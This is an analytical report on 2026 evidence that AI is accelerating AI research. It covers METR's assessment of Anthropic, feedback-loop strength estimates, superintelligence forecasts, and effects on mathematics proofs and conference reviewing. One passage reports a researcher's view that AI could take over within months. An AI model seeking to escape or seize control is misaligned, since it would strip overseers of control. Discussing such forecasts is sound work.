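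### What Anthropic left out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an unusual warning that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said this material could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the research process, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

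Readers can therefore check the trend on the index, at least roughly, but not the reasons for crediting AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about some of it. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion.

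Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's, so these limits don't mean that METR exaggerated. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

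METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at observed or expected progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

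### The reasoning-model explanation

A change in training methods could also make the index rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration across the whole industry. For each of four measures of progress, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It tested each curve by fitting it to earlier data and using it to predict later results, usually six months ahead.

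Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the ECI, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit these three measures best. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and companies train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Scores made a one-off jump when these models arrived in 2024, and reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

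Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, so the result fits the idea that the gains came from training on particular kinds of task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is not much for detecting a change of pace.

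Epoch AI prefers to describe the trend with two straight lines, meaning that the pace changed once and then held steady, which is less dramatic than a self-accelerating loop. It could not rule out curves that keep getting steeper, and several of these predicted an individual measure about as well as the two lines did. Its data end in April 2026, so they include little of the period in which METR thinks AI's help mattered most.

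In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) used the reasoning-model explanation to challenge METR's result. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also suddenly doubled. As with OpenAI's models, the trend was roughly straight before and after the change. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later.

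This would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR's comparison period already contains OpenAI's faster progress, so the measured acceleration for the industry as a whole is smaller. DeepMind's trend stayed steady even though its staff also relied heavily on AI for coding, which supports the same explanation. METR would agree that factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what has sustained the faster pace since then, which the missing evidence was supposed to establish.

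Another possibility is that one large model distorts the trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a large step up from the company's earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that harder to believe and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

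dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test a combination of the two. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 times as steep as before also fits the points well. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic was moving about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The post also points out how wide the error bars are, and that 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as a cause, one of them as the biggest.

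A steady rise on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then stayed constant, growth is still exponential. It would be super-exponential only if the pace kept increasing, as in dprkay's account. A year of noisy scores from a handful of models isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

### Working back to the researchers

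If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled, its researchers must have sped up much more. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the missing evidence. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Better algorithms in turn depend on experimental compute as well as research labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.

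Cotra then accounts for the fishing-out effect, in which faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Because the human workforce grows no faster than before, AI has to help more every month just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That would help more than having ten times as many researchers, because of the stepping-on-toes effect.

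Cotra notes that her figure agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. This agreement is weak support, because Cotra says her own estimate could be far too high or too low, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

The code figures give a separate check on METR's estimates. If the calculation ignores the fishing-out effect, weights compute and labour equally, and attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, METR's main estimate of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 6, and its lower estimate of 1.4 requires about 2.7. Kwa's central figure for the spring of 2026 was 2.5, counting only AI's help with code, so the lower estimate fits with almost no adjustment. The main estimate fits only if AI also helped substantially with the rest of the research, or if uplift rose very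 quickly between spring and autumn as stronger internal models arrived.

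## Late 2026: From a measured speed-up to a forecast of superintelligence

After METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, several forecasters moved their predicted date for superintelligence up to 2027. Others found the same figures inconclusive. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the speed-up shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

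Nobody has observed AI progress under those conditions. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, total staff at the leading companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

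While those inputs keep growing, a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace. Suppose new chips and staff bring one unit of progress a month, and each unit makes AI useful enough to add another half unit, which is a loop strength of 0.5. That half unit adds a quarter, and so on, so the pace climbs towards 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units a month. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would gradually slow. A loop strength of 0.9 would raise the pace tenfold, but the sum grows without limit only if the strength is at least 1. A doubling is therefore good evidence that the loop exists, but not that it has reached that threshold.

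Some of Anthropic's speed-up may also have come from extra chips. METR was confident that training compute had not caused it, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule out experimental compute. Using Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research speed, he calculates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for these extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to less than half. His argument rests on what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic's actual figures could prove it wrong.

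Revenue from better AI may have paid for some of those chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic feedback loop is obviously operating already, but they expect it to be slower than the loop through research.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate of the loop's strength on 15 September 2026, seven weeks before METR's report. They multiply three numbers:

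loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5

The return to research is the returns ratio, λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. The 6.5 measures how much the Epoch Capabilities Index rises with efficiency. A 1 per cent improvement in efficiency adds 0.065 points, and a doubling adds about 4.5.

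The threshold of 15 per cent per ECI point can be derived from one turn of the loop. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, 0.065 points raise it by about 1 per cent. With a return of 1, that extra effort improves algorithms by another 1 per cent, just enough to repeat the cycle. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

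To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives almost exactly that uplift. With this gain, the loop's strength is a little under 0.6.

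This is probably a generous reading of the survey. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they apply it to all research effort even though it describes only human work. But the other inputs are also uncertain.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | A 2024 estimate that covers only the initial training of models |
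| Growth in research effort | 3-fold a year | Growth in staff and chips; nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each |
| ECI response to efficiency | 6.5 | The relation between compute and scores, assuming better algorithms act like extra compute |
| Gain in effort per ECI point | 9% | Staff opinions of their own productivity |

Changing one of these inputs can reverse the conclusion. Another estimate, which covers the whole development process, puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year, because coding agents now do much of it, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. The last input in the table is the weakest, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no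 evidence for it.

Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a comparison by Anthropic, its 2025 models made better research decisions than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. An average over 16 points is a poor guide to the gain from the latest one or two, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough but could become so in the near future.

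### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) writes that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He published this on 27 September, also before METR's report. In his chart of the loop, he refers readers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

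In their formula, a loop that is five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. That would mean AI had raised total research effort only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. This estimate is reasonable for anyone who distrusts staff reports of their own productivity, or who takes into account that people's work is only one part of research. So Naam's position could follow from a lower estimate of how much AI was helping, without a different theory of growth.

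He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He adds that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks that measure it.

In September, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR has since found that one company accelerated, which makes his lowest estimates of the feedback loop harder to defend, although a doubling is still well short of a runaway. Naam writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he "could well be next". The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

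### Cotra's year

Cotra published her extrapolation on 6 November, the day after METR's report. She expects the roughly tenfold uplift she had inferred for Anthropic's researchers to keep growing as models improve, so that each advance takes less time than the last. If the acceleration compounds like this, she writes, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

A one-year forecast requires every further year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, to double the pace again. Progress now runs at twice its old rate, so the next doublings would take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and the calculated pace would reach infinity after 12 months. If each doubling takes two years' worth of progress instead, that happens after 24 months. METR's results look more like the slower version, since Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in a year while its pace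 doubled once. Both calculations assume that the pace keeps doubling, which it won't if the first doubling was a one-off.

Even a one-off speed-up could matter a lot. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that reasonable extrapolations put superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029, even if research accelerates no further. People can therefore accept a short forecast without believing in an intelligence explosion.

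Cotra's forecast relies on her tenfold figure, which is uncertain partly because it assumes that experimental compute and labour matter equally and that AI caused most of the speed-up. The extrapolation, which she calls "naive", also assumes that no new bottleneck appears.

Her tenfold uplift doesn't put the loop above the threshold if AI has been adding to research effort at a steady rate per point. With equal weights, ten times as much labour multiplies total research effort by only √10, or about 3.2. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to this and other figures, compounding the gain per point continuously.

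| Estimate | Rise in total research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's range | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 1.5 to 3% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cotra's tenfold uplift in labour | 3.2 times | 7% | 0.47 |
| Fourfold uplift applied to all research | 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twelvefold uplift applied to all research | 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

The last row is based on the highest informal reports from Anthropic's staff, taken at face value and applied to all of research, including experiments. Even then, the loop barely reaches 1. By October, Anthropic's internal models had probably also gained more than 16 points, which would lower Cotra's figure further. Her forecast therefore depends on the fact that most of the uplift arrived recently, which the average doesn't show.

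### Whether the gain per point is rising

Whether the loop's strength was above the threshold depends on when the tenfold uplift in labour arrived. If it came within the last seven ECI points, the strength over those points was about 1.07, but if it took eight, the strength was 0.94.

Some of the most aggressive forecasts extrapolate this rise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project argue that each point must recently have been adding a larger percentage to research output than the point before. They extend that increase in a straight line to estimate when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If the staff's reports of their uplift are accurate, this gives December 2027. If AI did nothing useful a year ago, the gain per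 point has risen more steeply, and the forecast is July 2027.

Their other simple extrapolations mostly give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gives February 2027 when they require it to match METR's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most of these methods use figures from a single company.

Tadepalli doubts that the uplift is anywhere near tenfold. He had earlier used a sevenfold figure himself, and then worked out what it implies. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experimental compute, to losing its best models. He suspects few people there would agree.

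OpenAI surveyed its researchers and found that the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

Asking people what they would give up is probably better than asking them for a multiple, because a trade-off makes them think about what the help is worth. But the answers compare new AI with slightly older AI, so they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects Anthropic's true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3.

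He sees further evidence in Google DeepMind's recovery. Six months earlier, he had considered DeepMind out of the race because its rivals had better internal models for doing research. Its Gemini 4 models have since closed much of the gap in public models, which would be surprising if AI uplift were now the main factor in who leads.

Tom Davidson, who modelled a software explosion before any of these measurements were made, thinks the gain per point is much larger than he used to believe. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of progress, while its AI labour increased much more than he would have expected from that rise. He counts this as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he thinks "could still go either way".

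### Whether returns diminish faster than AI improves

Both Cotra and Naam accept that ideas get harder to find. Cotra expects growing uplift to more than compensate, and Naam doesn't.

One experiment supports Naam, at least for now. METR researchers compared people and AI agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed gained. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, but they fit what Cunningham and colleagues call the apple-picking model, in which agents quickly collect the easy improvements and gain little from searching longer.

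This pattern could continue without producing a runaway if each new model could make improvements slightly beyond the previous model's reach. Each release would bring a burst of easy improvements and then a plateau. Research would accelerate only if each model opened up more new improvements than the last one did, and a single run isn't enough to tell whether that is happening.

The gains from AI can also run out because AI improves only part of the work. If training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an improvement takes few resources, as with code that runs finished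 models, and to help less with new model designs. They expect this unevenness to cause spurts of growth that end when the less-improved part becomes the bottleneck.

METR's result is evidence against an extreme version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra research labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows faster. Davidson thinks the result isn't evidence against a more moderate version, in which a shortage of chips caps progress at several times today's pace. A company progressing twice as fast as before wouldn't have reached that cap yet.

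### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even an accelerating loop might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which AI needs to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it valuable in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could therefore keep getting better at AI research, and probably at coding and mathematics, while its ability to run a business or judge a legal strategy improved much more slowly.

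Whether broad capabilities accelerate depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement carries over to them, and on whether that share is falling. If the effects of better algorithms on further improvement add up to more than 1, say 1.1, algorithmic progress accelerates. But if each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms also reduces the percentage gain in broad capabilities from the next one by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, and their growth slows. Progress would then speed up on a benchmark of programming tasks but slow down on most office work.

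A narrow acceleration might later spread. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples, which could help in every field. So the distinction weakens the inference from faster AI research to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the first won't lead to the second.

Tadepalli considers this the main dispute about superintelligence and thinks METR's report has no evidence on it. People who think superintelligence is far off often expect AI to master AI research fairly soon and then be held back by a lack of data from other fields, so the pace of research at Anthropic is not evidence against their view.

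Linch draws a different lesson. He notes that AI systems can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't yet run a medium-sized internet business. If such systems already speed up AI research this much, the research must be more like mathematics than like running a business. This makes the loop easier to close, because AI wouldn't need every human ability to do research well. It also makes success at AI research a worse guide to how well AI can do other work.

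ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, calculates how much this single premise matters. His model adapts one by the AI Futures Project and splits research judgement in two. "Transfer" is the ability to pick ideas that still work at large scale, which a company can check by running them. "Validity" is the ability to tell whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to check. He measures both in standard deviations and counts a year of progress at the pace of 2025.

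| Improvement in transfer per year of progress | Improvement in validity per year of progress | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

The slower rate delays the result by 20 months. The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and anyone who thinks this kind of judgement hardly improves with training could choose a lower figure and get a much later date. But someone who accepts 0.5 and the rest of the model would still expect such AI before 2030. The model would need a much stronger bottleneck to put its arrival decades away.

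### The forecasts and their record

The oldest forecast in this section comes from August 2025. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) whether AI progress would triple in speed. It would count as tripling if effective training compute, their measure of progress, grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

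The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18 per cent, but the experts raised theirs only to 20.5. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, whereas the superforecasters were split. These medians are fragile because the groups were so small and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

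METR's later estimate for Anthropic makes 8 per cent look low, but it doesn't settle the question in the pilot because it is for a doubling over one year at one company.

Jack Clark's 60 per cent forecast from May 2026 covers only the automation of AI research. Forecasts from November 2026 go further. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports how likely two well-known opponents now think it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

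| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 8 experts (median) | Threefold acceleration in a two-year period before 2029 | 20% |
| August 2025 | 10 superforecasters (median) | The same | 8% |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark | AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
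| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Explosion to AI beyond any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |
| November 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | over 50% |

Several other people changed their minds in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

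Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have tended to be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, up from 5, and that by early March her forecast seemed to her much too conservative. The new measurement was noisy, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up that its forecasters now infer from METR's report.

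This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stall. It is less useful for judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely, because the forecasters underestimated how fast AI was improving, which is a different question from how strong the feedback loop becomes once AI has taken over the research. They may also have overcorrected, if Tadepalli is right that extra compute explains much of the speed-up.

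Erdil and Kokotajlo don't regard 20 and 50 per cent as very far apart, and they agree that either is high enough to require a serious plan. They differ much more about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

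## 2025 and 2026: Whether knowledge is outrunning human decisions

Even on Erdil's slower timetable, governments, companies and scientists will have a lot to absorb over the next few years. Some of the best evidence on whether they can keep up comes from outside AI companies, in fields where people already have to check, understand and use what AI produces.

### A century of discoveries in a decade

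William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological development in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends meant that the number of AI researchers companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year.

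Growth that fast could go unnoticed until late. Suppose people contribute 100 units of research effort and AI contributes one. A year later people contribute 104 and AI 25, so the total has risen by 28 per cent. After another year AI contributes 625, and the total is nearly six times the previous year's.

The 25-fold figure is based on extending the trends of early 2025 to a point nobody has reached, and on treating AI and human effort as interchangeable, which Tadepalli disputes. But the forecast has a wide margin for error, because fivefold yearly growth would already be more than enough on MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions.

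To show what such a decade would be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

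MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that research could speed up tenfold while people think and act no faster. They compare this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If people sped up too, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. AI advisers could help people keep up, but some of the hardest decisions may come before anyone has advisers good enough to trust.

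They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, because researchers can make progress there by reasoning and simulation. Drug development and particle physics should speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

### A proof in 88 hours

In mathematics, the prediction has held up well. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI says the search took 88 hours and formal verification another 17 (Cole, *Openai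 Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, 2026).

Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. Much of the speed therefore came from running many agents at once, which requires a problem they can work on in parallel.

The agents also had a good starting point. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a method called forcing, which uses a term in the equations that most experts leave out. According to Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Tristan Buckmaster had been pursuing it for about a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he alleges that OpenAI completed the work after hearing about their unpublished progress. OpenAI denies this. Whoever is right, the 88 hours cover only the last part of a search that people began years earlier.

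Checking the proof was fast because OpenAI had it translated into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is broken into steps so small that a program can confirm each one follows from the rules of logic and the steps before it. If any step is wrong, the program rejects the proof. People then have to check only that the definitions and the final statement, usually a small part of the whole, mean what mathematicians think they mean.

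Human referees can take years over the same job. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade writing a version that a computer could check, and finished in 2014. AI has cut the time needed to write such a version from years to hours, at least in this case.

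But a proof that has been checked in Lean can still be hard to understand. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove that the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier–Stokes without friction, can also blow up. Lean confirmed the proof, but Buckmaster found the AI's English explanation barely readable. The two mathematicians knew their theorem was true but were still trying to understand why when they heard rumours that OpenAI was working on the larger Navier–Stokes problem.

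This matters for later research because mathematicians value a proof partly for the methods they can take from it. If only AI systems can follow the proofs, those systems can still build on them, and mathematics could advance quickly with few people able to say where it is going. Buckmaster has asked for a "serious and unhurried discussion" of what mathematicians should do next.

Engineers have little to absorb from the proof. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked several experts what it would change. Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, answered "not much". Engineers already treat the equations as an approximation that works well under ordinary conditions, and the proof concerns a highly contrived flow.

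Beroz also describes a much slower process than finding a proof. Developing a new aeroplane can take a decade and cost $30 billion. About half of the time and money goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests, so the aeroplane would still take about five years if AI did everything else instantly. But engineers rely on those tests because their simulation software is poor, so better software could shorten this stage too.

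### Twice as many papers

Theoretical computer scientists have had to deal with many AI-assisted results at once. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for both 2025 and 2026, and lists 1,665 for 2027.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the organisers' reasons for expecting a surge in submissions. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or why anyone cares about it. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions after a talk. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The total slightly exceeded that range even with the rules in place.

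Each author may now submit at most five papers, under their own name, and every submission is public. An author must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers can both use AI if they disclose it.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks the rules are mainly a way to limit the flood of submissions. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), he welcomes making submission harder but sees drawbacks. The five-paper limit could hurt students whose supervisor is prolific, and judging videos could disadvantage people who aren't native speakers of English. Public submission also lets rivals build on unfinished work, so some authors may hold papers back or use AI to finish them sooner.

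The programme committee has 99 members and three months to decide. There are about 17 papers per member, up from 8, and each paper needs several readers. Watching all the videos once would take roughly 700 hours.

Machine learning conferences are under even more pressure. STOC's organisers report that ICLR, one of the largest, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they are new to the major conferences.

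AI can also do some of the checking. AISTATS, another machine-learning conference, gives every 2027 submission an AI-written review focused on factual errors. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) expects AI to make reviewing faster and better, but also observes that papers produced almost entirely by AI and good enough for major conferences are becoming more common. If AI checks papers as quickly as it writes them, the shortage will be of people who can decide which correct results deserve attention.

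STOC's organisers agreed on their rules within one yearly cycle, which is quick for an academic body, but submissions doubled in the same cycle. They call the rules experiments and will not know how well the experiments worked until after the conference.

### Papers, discoveries and breadth

The number of submissions can double without the number of discoveries doubling. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi, Xinyu Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and identified authors whose abstracts began to show signs of AI-assisted writing. Those authors then posted about 36 per cent more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, 53 per cent more in biology and 60 per cent more in the social sciences than similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs.

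The extra papers were harder to judge. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to be published later in a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. Reviewers short of time can therefore no longer use sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful work, and they now have more papers to read.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences since 1980. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted work was about 5 per cent narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

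Productive scientists with large budgets may be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates the tools' effect. The data also include decades of older machine learning, which works best where data are plentiful and so draws researchers to the same questions. Language models might have a different effect. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who used them cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent papers. Neither result shows that AI has made scientists discover more, and the earlier dispute over declining disruptiveness suggests that citations are an unreliable way to settle that question.

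The best-known direct measurement of discoveries is unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 working paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

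The Navier–Stokes proof is a discovery, so AI is doing more than inflating the number of papers. But a few spectacular results in mathematics aren't enough to estimate the rate of discovery across science, and mathematics is unusual in having an easy and reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

### AI as a normal technology

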